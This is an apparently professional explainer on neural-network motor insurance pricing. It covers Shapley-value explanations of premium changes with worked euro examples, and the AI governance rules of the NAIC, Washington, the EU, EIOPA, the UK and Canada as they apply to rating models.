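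These tests check claims, not how a customer's premium changes over time, so the insurer should also track how many customers pay more after a claim-free year and compare actual renewal changes with its pre-launch forecast. Complaints and cancellations, broken down by the size of the increase, can reveal problems before enough claims arrive to test the model.

Cancellations also affect how much an insurer collects under a cap. In Virginia, an insurer may assume in its projections that every current customer renews. But customers who are overpaying because of a limit on decreases have more reason to leave than those whose capped premiums are too low. The insurer could then collect less than it forecast even if the model predicts claims correctly.

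## Explaining a price change to the policyholder

A customer whose premium has gone up will want to know why, but the usual tools for explaining a neural network show only why the customer's price differs from the average. Suppose a premium rises from €600 to €652.08 while the average customer pays €700. These tools list what makes the premium €47.92 lower than average, such as a good bonus-malus score, but not what caused the €52.08 increase.

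To explain a price change, the insurer needs the customer's rating factors at both renewals and both versions of the model. This includes the old network's exact weights, because retraining it would give slightly different prices. Subtracting last year's explanation of the price from this year's can mislead, because each explanation compares the price with that year's average, and the average has changed too. A driver whose bonus-malus score stayed at 50 could appear to pay more because of that score when only other drivers' scores had improved.

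### One premium and three changes

In this invented example, three things happen to a €600 premium. A claim-free year multiplies it by 0.95, the car's extra year multiplies it by 1.04, and a refit of the model multiplies it by 1.10:

600 × 0.95 × 1.04 × 1.10 = €652.08

The percentages are clear, but the amounts in euros depend on the order in which the insurer applies them. The claim-free year saves €30 (5% of €600) if it is applied first and €34.32 (5% of €686.40) if it is applied last.

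| Order of the steps | Bonus-malus | Vehicle age | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus-malus, vehicle age, refit | −€30.00 | +€22.80 | +€59.28 |
| Bonus-malus, refit, vehicle age | −€30.00 | +€25.08 | +€57.00 |
| Vehicle age, bonus-malus, refit | −€31.20 | +€24.00 | +€59.28 |
| Vehicle age, refit, bonus-malus | −€34.32 | +€24.00 | +€62.40 |
| Refit, bonus-malus, vehicle age | −€33.00 | +€25.08 | +€60.00 |
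| Refit, vehicle age, bonus-malus | −€34.32 | +€26.40 | +€60.00 |
| Average | −€32.14 | +€24.56 | +€59.66 |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint venture among its members. In general, the share of change j is

φⱼ = sum over C of [|C|! × (q − |C| − 1)! ÷ q!] × [ν(C and j) − ν(C)]

Here q is the number of changes, C runs through every set of changes that leaves out j, |C| is the size of that set, and ν(C) is the premium after only the changes in C. With three changes, the weights are 1/3 for the first and last positions and 1/6 for each of the two ways of coming second. The saving is therefore

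1/3 × €30.00 + 1/6 × €31.20 + 1/6 × €33.00 + 1/3 × €34.32 = €32.14

Richman and Wüthrich list four conditions that only this division meets in full. The shares add up to the total change. Two changes with the same effect in every combination get equal shares, and a change that never affects the premium gets zero. The shares are linear, so if the premium is the sum of a liability premium and a theft premium, the insurer can calculate the shares for each cover and add them.

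Explaining the effect of three changes on the price requires only eight premiums, one for each combination of the changes, and a network can calculate these instantly. Explaining the price level with nine rating factors involves 512 combinations, and each one requires an average over other customers.

If the model multiplies relativities, the customer may not need Shapley values, because the changes are −5%, +4% and +10% whatever order they are applied in.

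### When the changes interact

In a network, the effect of the car's age can depend on the bonus-malus score. Leave the refit aside and suppose the network gives these premiums:

| | Car aged five | Car aged six |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's score | €600.00 | €606.00 |
| This year's score | €570.00 | €592.80 |

The customer's premium falls from €600 to €592.80, as in the first example before the refit. But the claim-free year now saves €30.00 (5.0%) if it is applied first and €13.20 (2.2%) if it is applied last, so even the percentage depends on the order. Together, the two changes leave the premium €16.80 higher than the sum of their separate effects would. The Shapley calculation assigns half of that amount to each change, which makes the claim-free saving €21.60.

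No two premiums in the table differ by €21.60, so the customer could not check the figure by asking for another quote. The insurer could instead tell the customer that the premium would have been €606.00 with last year's score, which is a real output of the model and is easy to understand. However, the effects calculated this way do not sum to the total price change. In the first example, undoing each change on its own gives −€34.32, +€25.08 and +€59.28, which sum to €50.04 instead of €52.08.

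### Splitting the effect of a refit

The refit is the largest item in the first example, and "we updated our model" explains very little. A network has no rating tables to replace one at a time, but the insurer can use the linearity of Shapley values:

1. Take the customer's current details and one fixed reference group of customers.
2. Calculate the Shapley values of the logarithm of the price under the old model, and again under the new one.
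3. Subtract the old values from the new ones and take exponentials, which turns the differences into multipliers.

The refit's factor of 1.10 might be the product of 1.03 for the average change in the reference group, 1.05 for the customer's region and 1.017 for driver age. Using the same reference group for both models avoids the problem of the moving average.

The split can still be unstable, because a refit can shift an effect between correlated factors. The insurer should repeat the calculation with several random seeds and report two factors together if the effect keeps moving between them.

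### Correlated factors

A calculation with a reference group needs a predicted price for a customer when the model knows only some of the rating factors. There are two common ways to fill in the rest. Unconditional SHAP (SHAP is the usual name for Shapley values applied to predictions) takes the missing factors from the whole portfolio:

ν(C) = average of f(customer's factors in C, other people's remaining factors)

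Conditional SHAP averages only over people who match the customer on the known factors:

ν(C) = average of f(X) among people with the same factors in C

When Richman and Wüthrich explained the predicted claim frequency of a 20-year-old French driver, the unconditional version gave the bonus-malus score a large share that no data could support. Like partial dependence, this version combines age 20 with bonus-malus scores as low as 50. For another driver, with a common combination of age and score, the two versions gave similar results.

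The conditional version is harder to calculate because each set of known factors needs its own average. Training a separate network for every set would take 512 networks with nine factors. Richman and Wüthrich train a single one, the conditional expectation network, on three copies of the data:

- The first copy shows all the factors, and the target is the original model's prediction.
- The second hides all of them, and the target is the average prediction.
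- The third hides each factor with probability one half, and the target is again the original prediction for the full record.

In the third copy, the network cannot recover the hidden factors, so the squared error that training minimises is lowest when it outputs the average prediction for people who share the visible ones. This is the conditional average the method needs. To hide a number, the software replaces it with the value from one particular record, whose prediction is within 0.1% of the portfolio average. With nothing hidden, the new network's test loss was 0.2385, the same as the original's.

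Conditional SHAP, however, can attribute part of the premium to a factor that the model ignores, if that factor is correlated with one the model uses. A customer who asks how the insurer used their data would get a wrong answer. Critics have argued for the unconditional version partly for such reasons, while Richman and Wüthrich prefer the conditional one when some combinations of factors do not exist. An insurer explaining a change between two renewals can often avoid the choice, because it knows the old and new values of every factor, and a mixture such as this year's score with last year's car usually describes a realistic customer.

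Near-duplicate factors can also distort a list of reasons. In the French data, population density and area code carry almost the same information, and the conditional calculation gave them similar shares of the improvement in accuracy. Suppose a move to a new address adds €30 to a premium, split equally between the two. Each €15 share would rank below a €20 increase from another factor, and the address might drop out of the top three reasons. The insurer should add up the shares of related factors before ranking them.

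### Checking the explanation before sending it

To explain a price change, the insurer has to choose whether to start from the price the customer paid last year or from the full price before any cap. The earlier customer's premium was due to rise from €600 to €810, but a 10% cap limited the bill to €660 at the first renewal and €726 at the second. The full price is €810 in both years, so comparing the model's outputs would show no change to explain at the second renewal. The notice therefore has to start from last year's bill and mention the cap.

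Richman and Wüthrich compared three sets of SHAP values for 1,000 randomly chosen policies. The unconditional values and those from a boosted-tree approximation of the network were fairly similar, and both differed from the conditional values. Two methods can therefore agree without either handling correlated factors well. The tree-based values also explain the approximation rather than the model that sets the price. If the main reason for a customer's increase depends on the method, the insurer should find out why before giving the customer a reason.

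In the first example, €24.56 is a correct Shapley value for the car turning six. If the curve has an unjustified bump at that age, the figure is still correct, but the customer has no reason to accept it. The "rational explanation" regulators require must include a plausible link to the risk of loss, which no attribution method can supply. A better explanation tool would only describe the bump more precisely, so the insurer has to correct the price.

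### Washington's notice rule

Washington State has required insurers to explain premium increases since 1 June 2024. The state regulator described the rule as the first of its kind in the country. According to *Washington OIC Finalizes Updated Premium Change Transparency Requirements* (2026), a bulletin from the insurance agents' association PIA West, the regulator adopted an amended version on 2 July 2026, effective 2 August. The rule covers motor and home policies, including renters' insurance.

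| From | What the insurer must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | A reasonable explanation | On written request, for any increase at renewal |
| March 2027 | An explanation with up to three primary reasons | On written request, for any increase at renewal |
| January 2029 | A notice giving the reasons | Automatically for an increase of 10% or more, otherwise on written request |

PIA West's *Washington Insurers Must Explain Premium Hikes Under Expanded Transparency Rule* (2026) confirms the later dates, the limit of three reasons and the 10% threshold. Under the proposed text in the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Premium change transparency* (2026), insurers would have 20 calendar days to answer a request and would send automatic notices at least 20 days before renewal. The 2027 reasons would not need to include amounts, but the 2029 notices would have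 to give a percentage or dollar change for each reason.

The premium in the first example rises by 8.7%, so even in 2029 this customer would have to ask for an explanation. Without the claim-free year, the rise would have been 14.4%, so a careful driver's discount can keep an increase below the threshold. A 6% bump in a network's curve would also not reach the threshold on its own.

The proposal's list of primary factors includes driving record, mileage, garaging location, claims history, driver age, premium capping and rate changes. It also includes the age of property but not the age of a vehicle, and disclosing unlisted factors is optional. Read literally, the proposal would let the insurer report the refit as a rate change and leave out the increase for vehicle age. An insurer that wants its customers to understand the bill should still include the vehicle-age increase.

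Insurers objected that rating plans multiply many factors together, which makes it "nearly impossible" to isolate a dollar amount for each reason. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner replied in its *Concise Explanatory Statement* (2023) that nearly every breakdown insurers had sent it contained dollar amounts or estimates, and that an insurer could give percentages instead. For a GLM without interactions, the regulator is right. The claim-free saving in the first example is always 5%, and the dispute over euros concerns €4.32. The objection is stronger for a network, where the same saving could be 5.0% or 2.2%. Even then, the insurer can choose a method, apply it to everyone and label the amounts as estimates. The proposal allows estimates if the insurer explains how accurate they are.

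### Notices about credit data

Many US insurers use credit history to set premiums. They use an adverse-action notice to tell a customer that this information has led to a worse outcome. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner points out that notices under its state's insurance code cover only credit or insurance scores. In the first example, none of the three changes involves credit, so such a notice would not explain any of the €52.08.

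If a network uses a credit score, the score's effect on the premium may depend on the driver's age or region. An average effect could therefore be too high or too low for a particular customer, so the insurer should compare that customer's actual premium with the one they would pay at a neutral score.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted those words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The information she later received suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

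The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. An insurer can do this as easily with a network as with a GLM, by changing one entry and recalculating the premium.

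A company cannot refuse to explain a price change simply by calling its model a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the policyholder may see.

The ruling concerns credit scoring and does not settle whether the right covers insurance premiums. Article 22 limits the right to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. A renewal price that no employee reviews could well meet the first condition, but the second is less certain. A refusal of cover or a doubled premium is more likely to count as significant than a rise of €52.08.

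Even where the right applies, it covers how the insurer reached a particular decision, and the judgment does not require a comparison with last year's price. A customer who wanted one might have to request the information for both years and work out the difference, which few people could do with a neural network. Washington's rule is therefore more useful for understanding a price change, although it applies in only one state.

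### What complaints reveal about customers' understanding

Between February 2021 and January 2022, the Washington regulator received more than 5,000 inquiries and complaints about credit scoring and the transparency of pricing. The state had temporarily restricted the use of credit scores, and many insurers had sent customers notices about it. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner describes several cases in which the explanation failed:

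- An insurer blamed a $554 increase entirely on the credit rules. The regulator found that $272 came from the company's own rate revision, $142 from an added vehicle and $138 from a switch to monthly payments.
- After a 39% increase, a motorist heard that insurers look at thousands of things, and then that no employee at any level could see the reasons.
- A customer with a 16% increase eventually received large tables that were hard to read.
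- Another insurer needed three attempts. Its second answer contained financial charts and terms such as "credit neutralization factors".

The first explanation was easy to understand but wrong, and the tables, though possibly accurate, were of little use. Some customers who did get a clear breakdown found that the insurer had mistakenly removed a discount or charged for cover they had not requested, and their premiums came down. This is good evidence that explanations can help people catch errors.

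Insurers cannot tell from complaints how well a typical customer understands a notice, because people who are satisfied or have given up do not write in. When insurers warned that more detail would confuse customers, the regulator answered that no consumer had told it so, but nobody had yet received the new notices. An insurer could test draft notices by showing them to customers and asking which change raised the premium most and what the price would have been without it. It should ask separately whether they think the increase is fair, since a customer can understand a reason and still reject it.

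### A poor notice and a good one

The following notice describes the first example.

> Your premium has risen from €600.00 to €652.08. Our pricing model considers thousands of factors. The main contributions to the change were €59.66 from an update to the model, €24.56 from your vehicle's age and −€32.14 from your bonus-malus. We calculated these amounts using Shapley values.

The amounts are all correct and add up to the whole increase. But the customer cannot tell what the update changed or why a car costs more to insure at six years old than at five. The notice also gives no details to check and nobody to contact.

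Rewording the explanation would not supply the missing reason for the vehicle-age increase. If the insurer looks for a reason, finds none and removes the increase from the model, the premium becomes €600 × 0.95 × 1.10 = €627.00. The insurer can apply the steps in a fixed order and show the running total after each one, so the customer can check each line with a calculator.

> Your motor premium will rise by €27.00 (4.5%) at renewal, from €600.00 to €627.00. You had no at-fault accident last year, which lowers your premium by 5%, to €570.00. Repairs have become more expensive, so our prices have gone up by 3% on average, bringing your premium to €587.10. Drivers in your region had more accidents over the past three years than we expected, which adds 5% and brings it to €616.46. Drivers in your age group also had slightly more accidents than we expected, which adds about 1.7% and brings it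 to €627.00. With last year's bonus-malus score, you would have paid €660.00. We based your new premium on a bonus-malus score of 95, a driver aged 44, a six-year-old car and the address at the top of this letter. If any of these details is wrong, or you would like to know more, you can email or write to us at the addresses below. We will reply within 20 days.

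## Meeting the rules on insurers' use of AI

A policyholder needs a short explanation of one price, but a regulator examining the model behind it may ask who approved the network, how the insurer tested it and what happens when it goes wrong. Rules written for AI mostly concern these questions and add little to the law on what an insurer may charge. None of the main texts now in force limits the roughness of a price curve. Some do not bind insurers directly, and the European Union's strictest AI requirements do not cover motor insurance.

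### The NAIC's model bulletin

The main US text is a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which NAIC members adopted unanimously on 4 December 2023, according to JD Supra's *States Continue to Develop Law and Guidance in This Area*. Each state's insurance department can issue the bulletin under its own authority. It sets out how the department expects insurers to comply with existing laws, rather than creating new ones. Those laws govern unfair trade practices, claims handling, corporate governance and rating, including motor pricing.

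Insurers should have a written programme for managing their AI systems, with stricter controls where a mistake could do more harm to consumers. For predictive models, the programme should include an inventory, records of how the insurer developed and uses each model, and validation, testing and retesting. It should also include checks on matters such as interpretability, repeatability, robustness and drift, which is the decline in a model's performance as conditions change.

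Repeatability and robustness relate most closely to erratic premiums. An insurer that did not keep its network's weights could not reproduce last year's prices. A network whose price jumps when a car turns six is arguably not robust, but the bulletin has no test for such jumps and does not mention smoothness or monotonicity.

Connecticut adopted its version on 26 February 2024, the third state to do so after Alaska and New Hampshire, JD Supra reported. By 2025 about half the states had issued a version. Colorado and New York have their own rules on external data and AI. In a state with neither a version nor its own AI rules, the ordinary rating law still applies to a neural network's prices.

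### The evaluation supplement and its pilot

The NAIC has since written a set of questions that examiners can use to check whether insurers do what the bulletin describes. In 2026, the NAIC renamed it from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

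Twelve states began testing the supplement in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire. Version 5.0, a draft from the end of August, has four exhibits and is among the meeting papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

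| Exhibit | Information requested | For a neural motor model |
|---|---|---|
| A | Numbers of AI systems and models by business area, and a model inventory | One entry for each model in the rating system |
| B | The insurer's AI programme, as a narrative or a checklist | Who tests, approves and monitors rating models |
| C | Fifteen items on each high-risk model | Purpose, limitations, testing and compliance |
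| D | Sources and uses of 25 types of data | Driver age, location, claims history and vehicle data |

On 17 September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC was broadening the pilot. The August draft already had a new machine-learning section that classes GLMs as a machine-learning technique and warns that they too can cause unfair discrimination. The change matters more to an insurer that hoped to avoid the questions by choosing a simpler model than to one using a neural network, which was always likely to count as AI.

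Exhibit A has separate columns for GLMs, generative or agentic AI, and other models. Suppose a motor rating system uses one network for claim frequency, another for severity and a GLM for theft. The insurer would report one AI system containing one GLM and two other models. If each network's prediction is an average over 20 training runs, the insurer could sensibly list each average as one model and record the 20 runs in the documentation.

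The draft would probably still cover the network even if the insurer kept it out of the final rate table. Its examples of ratemaking include choosing how to group a rating factor's values and which interactions to use, and a complex model does both when an insurer uses it to design a surrogate GLM. The examples also include price optimization.

The draft defines neural networks, including the fully connected kind used for motor claims, but sets no special requirements for them. Exhibit C covers drift, accuracy, unfair discrimination, and uses or inputs outside the range of the training data. Under that last item, an insurer could record that its predictions are unreliable for 20-year-olds with the best bonus-malus score. The draft has no question about ICE curves, smoothness or the direction of a price change.

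Regulators can choose whether to use the exhibits, but an insurer normally has to answer a request made under examination or other legal authority, which regulators should cite when they ask for information. The draft states that its questions about an insurer's AI programme create no new requirements. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* describes a pilot request as a de facto early examination that may influence what regulators look at next. The working paper NAIC (2026) notes that the pilot does not prevent states from taking other action on AI.

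The working group planned two rounds of public comment in the autumn, followed by a vote on version 7.0 at the NAIC's fall meeting. An insurer that receives the exhibits now should check which version the state is using.

### Models and data from vendors

Under the bulletin, an insurer remains responsible for a model it buys. It should check the vendor before signing and seek contract terms that let it audit the vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators.

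A separate NAIC group is working on direct oversight of vendors. Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) describes a proposed framework under which certain suppliers of data and models would have to register if insurers use their products in ways that directly affect consumers. At the March meeting, the group considered industry comments that could narrow the registration triggers. Mitchell Williams' *National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) Spring 2026 Meeting Summary* (2026) lists pricing, underwriting, claims and fraud detection among the services covered. The planned standards cover model and data integrity, consumer protection and continuing monitoring, with safeguards for vendors' intellectual property.

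The framework would bind vendors only where a state gave it legal force. Registration would help a regulator identify the company behind a vehicle score, but the insurer would still have to find out whether that score makes its own prices jump.

### Connecticut's proposal for ongoing testing

Connecticut may go further than the bulletin. In *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December that insurers there would also need mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions. The proposal is not yet binding. Its stated subjects are underwriting and claims, so a motor insurer would need to check whether the draft's definitions include a model that only calculates rates. A model that also decides who gets an offer, or which price tier they enter, is more likely to be covered.

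Ongoing testing would suit neural rating models, because refitting one can change all its curves. A halt mechanism is harder to apply to prices. An insurer can stop a claims system from paying automatically and let employees take over, but it cannot quote for motor cover without a price, so to halt a rating model it would need an earlier set of rates that it could still lawfully use.

Connecticut currently relies mainly on a bulletin, the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), and a yearly certificate, the department's *Artificial Intelligence Certification*. The certificate applies only to insurers based in the state and includes an option for those that do not use AI systems covered by the bulletin. According to Law360's *What New Conn. Insurance Bulletin Means For Data And AI*, the certificate replaced a 2022 one that focused on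 insurers' use of big data, including third-party models.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its demanding requirements apply only to uses classed as high-risk. For insurance, Annex III of the Act lists AI systems used to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in motor insurance.

A health insurer with a high-risk pricing model must manage the model's risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and provide for human oversight. The model must also be accurate and robust, and perform consistently throughout its life. These rules require some stability, but they do not limit how much prices can differ between two similar customers. A model can meet the Act's definition of an AI system whether or not it is a neural network.

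These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. Life and health insurers can find the applicable date in the current consolidated text. Motor models are outside the high-risk category whichever date applies, but an insurer that uses the same pricing software for health cover would have to treat that use separately.

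### The EIOPA opinion

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It covers insurance uses of AI that the EU AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, so it is more relevant to motor pricing than the Act is. The opinion explains existing insurance law and creates no new duties. EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors, so a French or German motor insurer will encounter it through questions from its own supervisor.

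In its opinion on AI, EIOPA expects insurers to assess the likely impact of each AI system and match their controls to it. The controls cover fairness, data, documentation, explainability, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An insurer could use ICE curves and repeated training runs as evidence of robustness, but the opinion sets no standard for the shape of a curve.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and the IAIS

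UK insurers have no separate AI rulebook, and the FCA has said that it plans to rely on existing regulations rather than add new ones for AI. For motor pricing, these include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, provide fair value and monitor the results. These rules apply whatever model an insurer uses. The Bank of England's model-risk principles for banks do not apply to insurers.

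The Consumer Duty has no smoothness test either. Still, an insurer that monitors customer outcomes should notice if many careful drivers pay more after a claim-free year, and it would have to decide whether those prices give fair value. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish guidance by the end of the year on applying its consumer protection rules to AI, so insurers should check for new guidance.

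Canada has taken a different approach, with a guideline that covers models of every kind and expressly includes AI and machine learning. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, the federal regulator, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Under the guideline, federally regulated insurers should keep an inventory of their models, give each one a risk rating, and manage it from design through review, deployment and monitoring to retirement. The guideline is supervisory guidance, not a statute, and the provinces remain responsible for approving motor rates.

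The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published an application paper on AI in July 2025. The paper explains to supervisors how existing international principles apply to governance, robustness, transparency and fairness. It covers insurance generally and is not binding on insurers, but national supervisors may base their questions on it.

### The rules compared

| Text | Does it bind insurers? | Motor pricing | Evidence | Smoothness, stability or neural networks |
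|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Guidance in states that issue it; the laws behind it bind | Yes | Written programme, inventory, validation | Repeatability, robustness and drift |
| NAIC evaluation supplement | Not itself; a state can require answers under its own powers | Yes | Four exhibits and supporting documents | Drift; defines neural networks |
| NAIC vendor framework | No, still a proposal | Yes | Vendor registration and governance | No specific curve test announced |
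| Connecticut proposal | Not yet | Depends on its final scope | Ongoing testing and a way to halt AI actions | No specific curve test announced |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from the applicable date | No; life and health only | Risk management, documentation, logs, oversight | Consistent accuracy and robustness |
| EIOPA opinion | No; guidance for supervisors on binding law | Yes | Impact assessment and matching controls | Robustness |
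| UK conduct rules | Yes | Yes | Fair value and monitoring of outcomes | Nothing specific |
| Canada's E-23 | Supervisory guidance from May 2027 | Yes, for federally regulated insurers | Inventory, risk rating, review, monitoring | Covers machine learning; no curve test |
| IAIS application paper | No | Yes, as general guidance | Depends on the national supervisor | Robustness |

### The file for a neural motor model

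An insurer can answer most of these questions with one well-organised file. The example below uses invented figures and follows the NAIC's August draft because it lists the requested information in the most detail. The example insurer has 200,000 motor policies and collects $180 million in premiums a year.

**The inventory entry.** The first page identifies the model and its use.

| Field | Entry |
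|---|---|
| Name and version | Motor claim frequency network, 3.2 |
| Purpose | Predicts annual claims for new and renewing customers |
| Business area | Ratemaking |
| Type | Other machine learning: neural network trained with smoothness and monotonicity penalties |
| Human involvement | Automated; no employee reviews individual prices |
| Consumer impact | Direct: changes the premium |
| Financial impact | Material |
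| Inherent risk | High |
| Developer | Internal, with vehicle data from a vendor |
| Known limits | Few claims for drivers under 20 and cars over 25 years old |

The draft defines inherent risk as the risk before any controls, so the insurer cannot use its smoothing of the curves as a reason to call the model low-risk. If the network set all premiums 3% too low, the insurer would lose $5.4 million in a year, which is above the $5 million it treats as material. The effect on customers would justify a high risk rating even if the possible loss were smaller.

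The entry should link to the exact weights, the code, the training data and the random seeds. It should also link to the rate filing, so that a reviewer can confirm that the approved model is the one producing quotes.

An employee who did not build the network sets the limits for the validation and constraint tests before seeing the results. In the first test, this employee changes every customer's driver age, vehicle age and bonus-malus score to next year's values, assuming no claim, and leaves the overall rate level unchanged.

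| Test | Limit | Version 3.1 | Version 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers whose premium rises by over 3% after a claim-free year | 1.0% | 2.3% (4,600) | 0.7% (1,400) |
| Largest price rise when only the bonus-malus score improves | 1% | 7% | 0.8% |
| Average price difference between two separately trained versions | 3% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Test loss compared with the current GLM | At least 0.5% lower | 0.9% lower | 0.8% lower |

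Version 3.1 predicts claims slightly better but fails the first two tests. The team strengthens the smoothness and monotonicity penalties on the bonus-malus score and trains version 3.2, which passes. The validator must still review the increase for the remaining 1,400 customers. The validator finds that all of them are over 75, checks the increase against claims held back from training, and records that those claims support it. If the claims did not support the increase, the insurer would have to correct it, even though it affects fewer than 1% of customers.

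The same part of the file should contain the tests for unfair discrimination, the forecast of rate disruption and a sample of the notices customers will receive. It should report tests on the final premium as well as on the network.

**Approvals.** The validator signs the rejection of version 3.1 and the acceptance of version 3.2. The chief actuary approves the rates, and a compliance officer confirms that the state permits every rating factor. Each signature needs a date, a reason and any conditions, such as a second review after six months. The board or one of its committees receives a summary of the high-risk models.

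Insurers should keep the rejected version in the file, because a signature on every model with no record of a rejection would be weak evidence of real review. At the working group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of the credit rating agency AM Best suggested that insurers should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. Most companies answer his questions about governance by saying that a human is in the loop, but he has seen little written documentation.

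**Monitoring.** The insurer decides in advance what each warning will lead to.

| Warning | Action |
|---|---|
| The model's ranking of customers by risk deteriorates significantly | Begin a refit |
| Actual claims differ from predicted claims by more than 5% in a quarter | Check the cause; consider changing the overall rate level |
| More than 1% of claim-free customers face a model-driven rise of over 3% | Suspend further rollout and investigate |
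| The insurer refits the model or changes its inputs | Repeat all validation and constraint tests |

At a claim frequency of 7.4%, the insurer expects about 3,700 claims a quarter, so chance alone would rarely produce a 5% difference. The file should record what employees did after each warning. According to Imsirovic, a dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence.

The insurer should also prepare a fallback, such as the previous GLM, in case of a serious error. In a state that requires insurers to charge their filed rates, switching off the network could break the law, so the insurer should agree with the regulator beforehand on how to return to the old rates.

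The vendor supplies each car's power rating, which the network uses to predict claims. As evidence, the insurer keeps the contract, the definition of the rating, a record of every version and its own test results. The contract gives the insurer advance notice of changes to the rating and the right to test them.

Suppose the vendor revises the ratings of 8,000 insured cars. The insurer runs the same network on the old and new ratings and finds that 640 premiums would rise by more than 3%. It keeps using the old ratings until the validator has reviewed the vendor's evidence for the change. Without this test, hundreds of customers could have paid more even though neither their cars nor the network had changed.

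The file would need few additions in other jurisdictions. A Canadian insurer could use the inventory and risk rating for E-23, a UK insurer could add evidence of fair value, and an insurer reporting to an EU supervisor would add its impact assessment. No set of documents guarantees compliance, and a US regulator would still apply the NAIC white paper and state law to the rates themselves.

### Industry's complaints

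Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups heavily criticised the evaluation tool before the pilot began. In July 2026, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) set out detailed objections to version 4.0 of the tool. The ACLI represents life insurers, but most of its points also apply to motor insurers.

The ACLI's first concern is duplication, because an insurer operating in many states could receive similar requests from several of them, for both market conduct and financial examinations. The ACLI asked for explicit permission to send the same answers to each state. Under version 5.0, an insurer can point out that it has already given the information to a state, and regulators may, but need not, accept the earlier answers if they are still current. An insurer can also offer its existing inventory instead of completing Exhibit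 A.

The ACLI objected more strongly to Exhibit D, calling it burdensome and of limited value, and wanted the NAIC to delete it or restrict it to high-risk systems. The working group kept it, removed a column and told regulators that they could tailor the list to the line of business. The letter gives no estimate of the cost, so it is hard to judge how much these changes save. Listing the data sources for a motor network with nine rating factors should not take long. An insurer with hundreds of models and vendors has a better case for calling the exhibit burdensome.

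The ACLI also wanted to exclude models with transparent structures, such as GLMs and additive models. Its letter cites an analysis in which EIOPA attributed these models' risks mainly to governance and business practices, not to their architecture. That is a good reason to treat GLMs differently from neural networks, but a weaker one for leaving them out of a governance review, since governance is one of the main sources of risk EIOPA identified. The working group kept GLMs in but gave them separate columns, so that a regulator can decide to ask nothing further.

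The ACLI also proposed that fixed mathematical formulas should not count as AI systems. This could have excluded too much, because a neural network's weights normally stay fixed between refits, so an insurer could argue that its network is just a long formula. The August draft avoids this problem by defining an AI model as something that learns from data.

The working group accepted several smaller requests. It defined "AI model", limited the "other" category to uses with a consumer or financial impact, and dropped legal work and services to insurance agents from the list of business areas. It had published a second draft and responses to earlier criticism in November 2025, according to NAIC (2025).

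### Does governance protect customers?

Consumer advocates have the opposite complaint. When the NAIC was drafting the model bulletin, groups including the Center for Economic Justice objected that it concentrated on insurers' procedures instead of requiring tests of consumer outcomes. An insurer could have a complete inventory, an independent validator and a signed approval, and still charge 6% more for a six-year-old car without good reason.

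Regulators respond that the bulletin leaves existing law in place. Rates must not be unfairly discriminatory, whatever method produced them, and a state can act against an insurer even if its paperwork is perfect. The supplement goes further than the bulletin. Exhibit C covers how the insurer tested the model's outputs for unfair discrimination, and PYMNTS adds that regulators want to know whether a company can audit and explain an individual outcome.

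This addresses only part of the complaint. The insurer describes its tests, but the supplement sets no pass mark or standard method, so two insurers could report quite different tests and both appear diligent. An insurer could also test accuracy and average prices without looking at any individual customer's curve. A regulator can close much of this gap without a new rule by asking for the share of customers whose premium would rise after a claim-free year, the largest such increase, and the claims evidence for it.
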